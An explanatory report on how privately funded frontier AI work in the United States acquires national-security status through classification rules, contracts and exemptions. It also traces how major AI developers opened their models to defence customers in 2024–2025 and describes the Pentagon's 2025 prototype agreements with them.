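# How civilian frontier AI work can become national-security work in the United States

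## What national-security status means and what it changes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models mostly with private money and sell access to the public and to other firms. Civilian law governs most of this work. But some of the work is for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and part of that is subject to secrecy rules, special procurement rules or exemptions from civilian statutes. "National-security status" is an umbrella term for work that law or contract treats as defence or intelligence work in any of these ways.

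No American statute confers national-security status as a whole. A company acquires parts of it separately, for example through a contract or a clearance, and each part has its own legal test. These parts matter more now because the executive branch wants much more frontier AI in defence and intelligence work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source products unless security or the mission rules that out, in which case they may use customised versions or build their own.

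### Four things that people run together

A defence sale, a national security system, classified information and a legal exemption often appear in the same news story, but any one of them does not imply the other three.

Selling to a defence customer changes the least. If a Pentagon office buys chatbot subscriptions for drafting memos, for example, the seller takes on whatever clauses come with the contract, but the sale alone does not make anything about the model secret.

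Title 44 of the U.S. Code defines a national security system as a type of government computer system. A system qualifies if its use involves intelligence activities, national-security cryptology, command of military forces or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, or if it is critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission. It also qualifies if it is protected at all times by procedures for classified information. Routine business software (payroll, finance, logistics, personnel) can't qualify as mission-critical, but it can qualify on the other grounds. Logistics planning software on an ordinary Pentagon network is therefore normally not a national security system, but the same software on a permanently classified network is. The definition also covers systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf, so a developer's own servers could count.

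National-security status changes who oversees a system's security. The Department of Homeland Security oversees the security of ordinary civilian government systems, but not of national-security systems. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, issues the binding rules for these systems, and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence and code-making agency, can send emergency directives to agency heads. Civilian agencies own some of these systems too. The memorandum orders every agency to keep an inventory of them and sets up a working group to work out which civilian-agency systems belong on it, so the government itself evidently hasn't settled the boundary.

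A company can hold classified information without selling anything to the government, but it needs a facility clearance, which is the government's determination that the company may hold or access such material. For example, NSPM-11 directs agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI, and these may include sharing threat intelligence. A company could receive classified warnings about hackers through such a partnership. Software inside a weapon can also be part of a national security system even if it is unclassified.

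Exemption from a civilian law depends on that law's wording, which may base the exemption on a system's purpose or a contract's terms. Classified status is often neither necessary nor sufficient for exemption.

### The ownership test

The most important limit on secrecy for privately funded AI is the ownership test in President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs most American classification. Under this test, information can be classified only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or … under the control of" the US government. The order also requires the information to fall into one of eight categories and an official with written authority to make the decision. That official must find that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

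A powerful model might well meet the others. One of the eight categories is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which would include a model that can find flaws in military software. But danger alone does not make information classifiable. The practical reason, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a manual by the classification specialist Arvin Quist in the Federation of American Scientists' online library, is that classifying information will not stop it from spreading unless the government can control it through ownership, a contract or a statute.

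A NASA rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1203.405*, illustrates the test. It applies when NASA declines to support a private proposal but thinks the proposal would deserve classification "if it were under Government jurisdiction". NASA then advises the company why safeguarding would be appropriate, unless the explanation is itself too sensitive to share. NASA does not classify the proposal under this rule.

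Executive Order 13526 does not define "control", so an official could argue that a security agreement with a developer puts some of the developer's own work under government control. But under a 1986 Defense Department regulation that Quist quotes, officials could not classify the product of non-government research until the government acquired "a proprietary interest", unless the product incorporated or revealed classified information that the developer had already received. The regulation predates the present order and does not settle what it means, but it shows that the department once read the test narrowly. A narrow reading also fits the present order, which starts from what the government owns or makes.

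The order's second limit bars officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This protects less than it seems to, because the research must meet both conditions and the order does not define basic research. Much of the work on a frontier model is engineering, which may not count as basic research, and a study of how models find software vulnerabilities would relate clearly enough to national security. The limit also adds little for a company working alone with its own money, since the ownership test already covers that case. It matters more when the government has funded or helped produce the research, as in a university grant or a joint project.

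### One model in three steps

A hypothetical company trains a model with its own money, licenses a copy to an intelligence agency, and then builds a variant for that agency under contract.

Training gives the company the model's weights, which are the numbers the model has learned, and much knowledge about how to produce them. Officials cannot classify any of this under Executive Order 13526 as long as the training used nothing classified and the government has acquired no interest in the results.

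Suppose the company's own tests then reveal a reliable method of breaking into military networks. If the company is already a cleared government contractor, *§ 117.13 Classification* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) directs it to protect the finding as though it were classified and submit it to the interested agency. The executive order gives the agency 30 days to decide. In the meantime, the company can normally keep marking the material as its own proprietary information. The agency must still satisfy the ownership test before it can classify anything.

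The contractor regulation lists two conditions for classifying information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract, but has no "and" or "or" between them. One is that the information incorporates classified information to which the contractor had prior access, and the other is the ownership test. Both contain the word "must", so the natural reading is that both apply. On that reading, the results of a company that had never seen anything classified could not be classified, even if the government gained control of them. The 1986 guidance suggests that either prior access or a proprietary interest would be enough. Neither reading covers the company in the example.

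Privately funded AI work could become subject to classification rules if an engineer who had worked on a secret project put classified facts from it into the training data. Anyone who incorporates, paraphrases or restates classified information must carry its markings forward, a process called derivative classification, even when the new work is privately funded.

An agency that licenses a copy of a company's model installs it on a classified network. The agency can classify its prompts, the model's answers, the documents it connects to the model, its test results and the purpose of the work, because it produces all of these itself. If it does, company engineers who read the logs to fix a fault are handling classified information and need clearances.

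An ordinary licence lets the agency use the model's weights but leaves them the company's property. The agency does have practical control of its copy, especially since NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no vendor can disable or materially modify a system on which missions depend without the government's knowledge and approval. That arguably puts the copy "under the control" of the government, but classifying it would achieve very little, because classification attaches to information and the same weights would still be on the company's commercial servers. Quist describes the same problem with advanced microelectronics. By the time the military selected some of these technologies, commercial products already used them, so classification came too late to prevent their spread. The government could still classify their specific application to a weapon. With a licensed model, it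 is likewise sensible to classify the agency's use and leave the model itself unclassified.

When a company builds a variant of its model for an agency, it is producing something for the government, so the ownership test is met. The agency has to supply a specification that identifies which elements of the contract need protection, and the company has to follow it. If the other conditions hold, those elements can include the variant's weights, training data, test scores and training method.

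If the company trains the variant on secret intelligence reports, the rule on derivative classification also becomes relevant. Neither the order nor the contractor regulation mentions model weights, so it is debatable whether weights "incorporate" the documents they were trained on. But models can reproduce passages from their training data, so a careful security officer would treat the variant's weights as classified. The original model's status would not change.

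The hardest case is a general training technique that the engineers discover while working on the variant. They produced it for the government, so an official may be able to classify it, and the company could not then use it in its next commercial model. The order would not have covered the technique if the same engineers had found it a month earlier in the company's own work, with no classified input. A developer therefore has a strong reason to keep contract teams and their budgets separate from its main research, and to settle who owns the results before work starts.

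The official who classifies material also sets a date for declassifying it. If the official cannot determine an earlier date, the material stays classified for ten years from the decision, or for up to 25 years if it is sensitive enough. The company can challenge a classification it thinks improper. When a classified contract ends, the company returns what the government provided and what the company was due to deliver, though it may generally keep copies of government material for two years.

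### A scale of depth

The example shows why we learn little about an arrangement from being told that "the Pentagon uses this model." The scale below sorts such arrangements by how close secrecy comes to the developer's work building its own models.

| Depth | What happens | What can normally become secret |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a finished model | An agency runs the product that other customers can buy | The agency's inputs, outputs and purposes |
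| Customised copy | The developer or the agency alters a copy for government work | The alterations and, depending on the contract, the altered copy |
| Joint research | Government and company staff work on a problem together | Findings that the government produces, pays for or controls |
| Classified testing | Officials measure a model against secret tests, sometimes before release | The tests, the thresholds and the results |
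| Classified training | A model learns from classified data, or the training is itself a classified project | The weights, the data and the training methods |

Work that sits deeper on the scale does not always involve more money or effort. A customised copy may be a very large contract and leave the developer's main products unchanged. A classified test may take only days and change none of the model's weights, but it sits deeper on the scale because it can give officials access to a model that nobody outside the company has used. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this kind of testing for cyber capabilities. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may know less than the government about how its own model performed.

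### What changes in law

National-security status changes which rules a federal agency follows when it uses AI. NSPM-11 orders a separate policy for AI in national security systems, which should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect constitutional rights and privacy. It also points out that the Biden-era memorandum NSPM-11 replaced put more emphasis on human rights and civil liberties. The criticism of the text is fair. NSPM-11 requires respect for civil liberties and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for it, but leaves the detail to later policies. It also orders a classified annex, which the public will not be able to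 check.

These rules bind agencies. A developer's own duties come from other laws, and here the status buys less than one might expect.

The European Union's AI Act, which American companies must follow when they offer models in Europe, has the broadest exclusion. It does not apply to AI systems that public bodies or private firms market or use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A provider that markets one system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, and a military system comes under it if someone later uses it for civilian purposes. If an army uses a civilian product for defence, that use is excluded, but the Act still applies to the civilian product. The exclusion covers AI systems, whereas the Act has a separate set of duties for general-purpose models. A developer that sells a model across Europe still has those duties if it also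 gives a copy to the Pentagon.

California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. A contract that merely made compliance awkward would not seem to be enough, but one that forbade the company to disclose a particular model variant or incident might be. Because the company and the agency write the contract, they have some power to create such a conflict, though the developer's other duties would still apply. SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents to protect national security, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as that concern allows. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government,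 but none of these provisions exempts a company just for being a defence supplier.

It is less clear whether New York's RAISE Act gives way to federal contracts. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 had no general exception for national-security work and no clause yielding to federal contracts, though it allowed developers to redact information that federal law controls. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it along the lines of California's law, so the answer depends on the amended text rather than the 2025 wording.

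### Who can refuse

Quist's three sources of government control (ownership, contract and statute) also differ in whether the developer has to agree, and the cases can be sorted by that difference. The government ordinarily needs a developer's agreement to acquire an interest in its model or sign a contract with it, but a statute can bind the developer without its agreement.

Most of the ways frontier AI now reaches defence and intelligence work require the company's consent. These include purchases, research agreements and testing under Executive Order 14409, which calls for a "voluntary framework" and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing one. That statement limits only that section and does not repeal powers granted by other laws. The government can also put pressure on companies to consent. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts,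 as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. A company that refuses to sell may lose a lot of business, but the refusal itself breaks no law.

The compulsory routes are older and were not written with AI in mind. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that nuclear information can be "Restricted Data" from the moment of its creation, whoever creates it. A secrecy order can forbid an inventor to disclose what is in a patent application, and export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export. The ownership test in Executive Order 13526 does not protect a developer from any of these restrictions, because they rest on separate legal authority. The developer may keep its model but lose the right to share some of what it knows, and the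 restrictions do not oblige the government to buy or use the technology.

A company that voluntarily starts national-security work cannot always leave it completely. For example, it can turn down a second classified contract, but it still has to keep the secrets it learned under the first.

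## How AI developers came to accept defence work, 2024–2025

Most routes into national-security work require the developer's consent, and at the start of 2024 three leading American developers had published rules that seemed to refuse it. OpenAI and Meta banned military uses of their models, and Google had pledged not to build AI for weapons. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google had deleted that wording and Meta had made an exception to its ban. All three, along with Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, were offering models to American defence users. These changes removed the companies' own standing reason to refuse defence work, though they did not make any of that work secret.

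### OpenAI drops a word

A usage policy is a developer's list of permitted and forbidden uses, attached to its terms of service. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that "military and warfare" had been removed. The new policy forbade users to "use our service to harm yourself or others", for instance by developing or using weapons. OpenAI had not announced the change. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the 10 January edit only as making the policies clearer and adding "service-specific guidance".

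OpenAI had a reasonable complaint about the old wording. The company was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a spokesperson told Army Technology that it was unclear whether the word "military" ruled out such projects. An exception for defensive cybersecurity would have solved that problem, but OpenAI removed the whole ban. When The Intercept asked whether the new rule against harm covered all military use, the spokesperson declined to say, replying that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property.

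By that October, OpenAI (2024) described a formal process in which its product policy and national security teams reviewed each proposed use. It gave three mild examples of possible work: logistics, translation, and studying how to reduce civilian harm. Six weeks later it announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones, sensors and other military equipment. According to the press release, reprinted by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the partners would train OpenAI models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats. The models would help soldiers "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time".

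The Anduril project is a customised copy on the previous section's scale of depth, and it is much closer to combat than translation is. The partners confined it to defence against unmanned aircraft, although their release also mentions piloted aircraft among the threats that allied forces face. OpenAI kept its rule against weapons, and its *Usage policies* (2025) bar "weapons development, procurement, or use". Whether the project complies depends on what counts as part of the weapon. The interceptor that an operator fires is certainly a weapon, but software that summarises radar tracks for that operator is arguably not. OpenAI settled the question through its internal review and published no interpretation of the rule.

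OpenAI could change the rule on its own, and it has continued to change it. Its principles for national security partnerships, published in July 2026, do not categorically exclude offensive military operations or help with targeting. OpenAI still refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, or the use of force without "appropriate human judgment". The usage policy that takes effect on 20 November 2026 requires national-security customers to get OpenAI's approval, and allows OpenAI to exempt particular partners from some of its prohibitions. The weapons ban still applies to ordinary users, but readers can no longer tell from the policy what a government customer may do.

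### Meta makes an exception

Unlike ChatGPT, Meta's Llama models have weights that anyone can download after accepting a licence. The *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 forbids use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and for anything subject to the State Department's export rules for munitions.

On 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could now use Llama. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) described some routine work, such as Oracle's tool for summarising aircraft maintenance documents, but also said that Scale AI, a data and software contractor, was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". He named no military use that remained off limits to these customers. He wrote that countries using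 AI for national security were responsible for doing so ethically and lawfully.

Meta kept the ban for everyone else and repeated it in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which came out after the exception. The company decides which governments to exempt. It soon added Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 it extended the offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Kaplan 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg, said that Meta would consult the US government before adding more countries.

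Because an agency holds its own copy of Llama, it can train that copy on secret data inside its own network without Meta seeing the data or the result. Meta also cannot practically take the copy back. For the same reason, the ban is hard to enforce against people Meta has not exempted. Three days before Clegg's announcement, Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) carried a Reuters report that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama. Meta's policy prohibited this but had not prevented it. TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications* quotes a Meta official who called such use "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

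### Anthropic writes contracts

Anthropic's published rules restricted weapons work more than military customers. An early version told customers not to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons", which still allowed a good deal of office and intelligence work. In June 2024 the company wrote exceptions into its contracts with selected agencies. The main exception, according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military action. Disinformation, censorship systems, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons remained forbidden, according to the news report *Anthropic launches new Claude service for military and intelligence use*.

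That November, Anthropic agreed to supply its finished Claude models to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a data-analytics contractor with long experience of government work, and Amazon Web Services, which ran the servers. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, agencies would use Claude to review documents, find patterns in data and help officials make decisions. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models only for agencies that handle classified information. The Washington Times (2025) listed strategic planning and operational support among the expected uses, and quoted Anthropic as saying that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed the models.

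In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to let the Defense Department use Claude Gov to conduct cyber operations with a human involved, having previously allowed only tasks such as analysing cyber threats. The report relies on one unnamed source, and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to adapt the rules for a government customer if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and safeguards are adequate to limit the harm. Unlike OpenAI's edit of January 2024, an exception in a signed contract gives the customer a right to rely on it, so Anthropic would normally need the customer's agreement to tighten the terms before the contract ends.

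### Google and xAI

In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Unlike a usage policy, which restricts customers, the list restricted Google's own conduct. Google deleted the list in February 2025. In the new principles, it promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but names no type of weapon or surveillance that it will refuse to build. Google's leadership made both the original promise and this change on its own authority.

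xAI had much less to undo. Its general usage policy barred work on weapons of mass destruction and serious harm to human life, but not military use as such. In July 2025 it launched Grok for Government, which offered American agencies its commercial models, custom models for national security, and help from engineers with security clearances. It said that versions for classified networks would follow.

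### Why they changed

The companies most often give competition with China as their reason. According to the Anduril press release, the United States could lose its technological edge, and Clegg wrote that American open models should prevail over Chinese ones. Many executives no doubt believe this, but the rivalry was just as real in 2023, when OpenAI's ban was in force, so it does not explain the timing very well. A company would also be expected to make this argument to a defence customer whatever its motives.

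The defence revenue at stake has so far been small. Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* pointed out that OpenAI could tap the lucrative defence market after narrowing its ban, but the company's 2025 Pentagon agreement has a ceiling value of $200 million. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $10 billion that June, so even if the Pentagon spent the full amount in a single year, it would add about 2%. Meta gives Llama away, so it earned little directly from its exception. Money can still explain the policy changes if the companies expected defence sales to grow, or thought that a Pentagon contract would reassure other government buyers.

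There is less evidence that the companies wanted access to classified expertise. OpenAI gained access to Anduril's data on drone attacks, which would be hard to find elsewhere, but this data belonged to a private company, and the partners did not say that any of it was classified. In their announcements, none of the companies gave access to government secrets as a reason for the change.

Political pressure is a more convincing explanation for Meta than for the other developers. Two people with knowledge of the company said its executives feared harsh regulation of open models, according to Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*, and the Reuters report about China had sharpened that fear. Officials would have a reason not to restrict open models if American soldiers depended on them. Clegg's post fits this account. Fortune (2024) counted 13 uses of "open source"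 in it, shortly after the body that maintains the term had adopted a definition that excluded Llama.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all made their changes before the November 2024 election, so pressure from the Trump administration cannot explain them. President Biden's administration encouraged the trend with a memorandum on AI and national security in October 2024. OpenAI welcomed it the same day, but had dropped its ban nine months earlier. Google and xAI acted after Trump took office, when companies had more reason to please the new administration, though the timing alone doesn't prove that this was their motive.

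Another explanation is that the models improved. Axios' source said that Anthropic had been reconsidering its limits because AI systems had become more capable and reliable. This probably influenced all five companies, because a developer gives up very little by banning military use when its product is too unreliable for an army to want.

### What employees and critics said

The Anduril deal divided OpenAI's staff. Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI* quotes a Washington Post account of an internal forum in which some employees objected to the work and others supported it. Executives replied that militaries under elected governments should have the best technology, and that authoritarian governments would not hold back. The company also said that its policy team had vetted the project and that it had held feedback sessions with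 employees. Staff could therefore influence the decision but not veto it, and the partnership went ahead, whereas Google had decided six years earlier not to renew its Maven contract.

*OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) found no direct evidence connecting these disputes with the many departures from OpenAI in 2024. Some of those who left cited safety, but most said only that they wanted new opportunities.

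Outside critics made two main objections, and neither got a full answer. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that language models are too biased and inaccurate for war and that using them would increase civilian casualties. OpenAI answered, essentially, that its rules still banned harm. That answer does not cover mistakes a model makes during permitted work, such as summarising the intelligence that a commander uses to choose a target. Better models weaken Khlaaf's objection but do not remove it, because people also rely on better models for more serious decisions.

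Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, objected that OpenAI's ban on "weapons" would leave the company free to support the rest of a military operation, including its command systems. She said it would be "disingenuous" to treat these as separate from the weapon. The Anduril partnership eleven months later confirmed her reading of the policy. Whether the distinction is disingenuous is harder to judge. Plenty of people would help defend a base against drones but refuse to help bomb a city, and a company can reasonably do the same. But it would need a rule based on the purpose of the work rather than the type of product, which was the basis of OpenAI's rule.

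AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) argued that Meta's exception for military agencies appeared to contravene its own policy and created a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama. The apparent breach of policy is a weak legal argument, because a licensor can waive its own terms for anyone it likes.

### A private rule

A developer's freedom to waive its own usage policy is the policy's main weakness as a barrier to military use. The policy binds customers, but the developer can rewrite it without a vote, a hearing or a notice period. Members of the public who relied on OpenAI's military ban had no right to enforce it, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the company was enforcing it. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, only three of ten leading developers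 whose policies the center catalogued in 2023 disclosed how they enforced them. Also in 2023, OpenAI refused to tell The Intercept whether it would apply its ban to the Pentagon.

These policies still had some effect. While the ban stood, a salesperson at OpenAI could not easily pitch ChatGPT to the army, and an officer who used it for planning would have broken the terms of service. Because the policies were public, a journalist could also compare the two versions and make the company explain the change.

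A limit is harder for a developer to abandon once it is in a government contract, but the government can then contest it. The Pentagon fought Anthropic over such limits in 2026, and the dispute led the government to bar the company's products from agencies and contractors, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* notes.

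## Other transaction agreements with the Pentagon

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and, almost certainly, xAI signed other transaction agreements (OTAs) with the Pentagon. Congress lets the Defense Department use OTAs outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal buying. The name refers to transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants", so an OTA is not a contract in the ordinary legal sense. Both sides have to sign, so a developer can refuse one by not bidding. An OTA normally commits the developer to a project, such as a trial of AI agents in a military headquarters, but not to handing over the model itself.

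### Research, prototype, production

Congress first gave DARPA the power to make these agreements in 1989, temporarily and only for research. It later made the power permanent, opened it to the whole department and extended it to prototypes and production, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress. In 2017 Congress told the Secretary of Defense to prefer such agreements in research and prototyping programmes where appropriate, according to a note in the U.S. Code section *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*.

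Research agreements come under section 4021 of Title 10 and cover basic, applied and advanced research. They are meant for work with both commercial and military uses, and officials should get the other parties to pay at least half the cost where practicable. For example, a developer and the Pentagon could use one to study how well language models resist tampering, without building anything for soldiers to use.

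Prototype agreements come under section 4022. The project must be directly relevant to making military personnel more effective or to improving the department's equipment and systems. "Prototype" has a broad meaning here. It includes proofs of concept and pilots, and also new defence applications of commercial technology, so a chatbot that millions of people already use can be a prototype if the Pentagon is trying it on a new task. The department also has to meet at least one of four conditions:

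- a nontraditional defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part in the project;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement executive approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, one that in the past year has not held a defence contract subject to the government's full cost accounting standards, a test that frontier developers easily meet. Such a contractor can be large and have worked with the government before. GAO counts Microsoft as nontraditional, although the company received $1.7 billion through OTAs in fiscal years 2021 to 2024.

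The Pentagon can move from a prototype to production without a new competition if it chose the participants competitively, they completed the prototype successfully, and the original agreement provided for the follow-on. The production award can be another OTA or a standard contract, and it can be far larger than the prototype award. Microsoft's prototype of an augmented-reality headset for soldiers led to a ten-year production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion. After technical problems and delays, the Army cut the programme back and planned a new competition for a different version. It had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

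### Compared with an ordinary contract

| | Ordinary procurement contract | Prototype OTA |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Full and open competition is the norm, with listed exceptions | Officials hold a competition where practicable and design its procedure; follow-on production may need none |
| Cost accounting | Many large contracts require a government-specific accounting system, though purchases of commercial products usually do not | Usually no such system |
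| Intellectual property | Standard clauses set the government's rights, largely according to who paid for development; commercial software normally keeps the seller's licence | The parties negotiate the rights |
| Protest | A losing bidder can complain to the agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims | GAO considers little beyond whether the agency could lawfully use an OTA; the court's jurisdiction is unsettled |
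| Public disclosure | The government publishes basic award data; people can request the text, subject to exemptions | The same, with an extra five-year shield for some information that companies submit |

The intellectual property terms matter most to a developer that wants to keep its main research out of government control. Under the ownership test for classification, a clause giving the government rights in a new training method could also give it a basis for classifying that method. An OTA lets the developer negotiate that clause without starting from the standard terms. A developer with weak lawyers could end up with worse terms than the standard ones, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it did.

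Some protests against OTAs can still succeed despite the limits. In 2018 GAO upheld Oracle's protest against an Army production OTA for cloud services, because the prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production and the contractor had not finished the prototype. But if a rival merely thinks the Pentagon picked the wrong model, GAO is much less likely to consider its protest than it would be under an ordinary contract.

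Section 4021 provides extra protection against disclosure. Its official text on GovInfo exempts certain information from release under the Freedom of Information Act for five years, including proposals and technical information that companies submit in confidence. Prototype agreements rest on the same authority, so the protection should cover them too.

### The four agreements of 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the department, made an award to OpenAI in June 2025 and announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. Each of the four awards had a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out a series of tasks with limited supervision. The office's head said the department would use commercial AI in areas including combat, intelligence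 and business systems.

Official notices confirm that three of the awards are prototype OTAs. The Pentagon published the notice of OpenAI's award in June, and the Pentagon's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* lists those to Anthropic and Google Public Sector, Google's government subsidiary. The same list includes a third AI award, identical in amount and purpose, to AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company, but does not mention xAI. The CDAO announced four awards, and the notices name the other three companies, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the entity through which xAI signed.

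| Developer | Named awardee | Start | Obligated, and date of record | End date in record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | 16 June 2025 | About $2.0 million, March 2026 | 15 June 2027 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | 15 July 2025 | $1,999,998, August 2025 | 14 July 2027 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | 15 July 2025 | $1,999,998, August 2025 | 14 July 2027 |
| xAI (probable) | AIQ Phase LLC | 15 July 2025 | $1,999,998, August 2025 | 14 July 2027 |

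An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, whereas a ceiling is the most the government may spend. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, and the obligations in these records add up to just under $8 million, or about 1% of that. The CDAO may have committed more to the three July awards after August 2025. The total obligated to OpenAI had barely changed after nine months.

The announcements and the procurement records also disagree. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record for OpenAI's award, puts its maximum potential value at $1,999,999, not the announced $200 million. HigherGov's records for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*) each give a maximum of $1,999,998. Depending on whether they read only the records or only the press releases, someone could conclude that these were four small pilots or that the Pentagon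 had spent $800 million on frontier AI.

The completion dates also differ. The July notices estimated July 2026, but the records run to July 2027, and Anthropic described a two-year agreement. Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted OpenAI's award, which was due to finish in about a year, with big Pentagon technology contracts that spread their announced totals over many years. That was a fair reading of the June notice, but the CDAO later extended OpenAI's agreement by a year and left nearly all of the ceiling uncommitted.

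All four records list significant participation by a nontraditional contractor and report no funding from outside the government. The developers therefore seem to have qualified for the awards through their nontraditional status rather than by sharing costs. The records also mark all four awards as exempt from cost accounting standards.

The obligations do not measure how much the Pentagon uses these companies' models. According to CDAO, staff could already access many commercial models through an Army system for using language models and through data platforms such as Maven Smart System. That use may appear under a software reseller's or cloud provider's contract, with no mention of the developer's OTA.

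### OpenAI's path from prototype to production

OpenAI and the Pentagon described OpenAI's project differently from the start. OpenAI said it would prototype ways to improve administrative operations, such as how service members get health care and how staff analyse data on purchasing programmes, and would support cyber defence. All uses had to comply with OpenAI's policies. The Pentagon's notice described the work more broadly, as addressing "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains".

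The Intercept sued for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The records showed that the Pentagon had wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that seldom declines a request (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the final signed version, according to *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026). If so, a developer negotiating an OTA can get the Pentagon to drop a demand that would weaken the developer's control over its own model.

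By March 2026, the end date in the procurement record had moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and the maximum value had risen by one dollar, presumably for some administrative reason. The agreement was still an open prototype.

OpenAI's work for the Pentagon also grew outside its agreement with the CDAO. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, gave the company a separate one-year prototype OTA for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. The command obligated the full $3.5 million at once, more than the CDAO had committed under its better-known agreement. The record's service code falls under the government's education category, so the money probably paid for teaching staff to use AI rather than for training a model.

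OpenAI moved towards classified work at the end of February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a new Pentagon agreement on the 27th (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department) described the agreement as covering "advanced AI systems in classified environments". In March the company arranged to sell its models to defence and civilian agencies through Amazon's cloud, for classified and unclassified work. OpenAI had previously focused on unclassified government use, according to CNA's *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit*.

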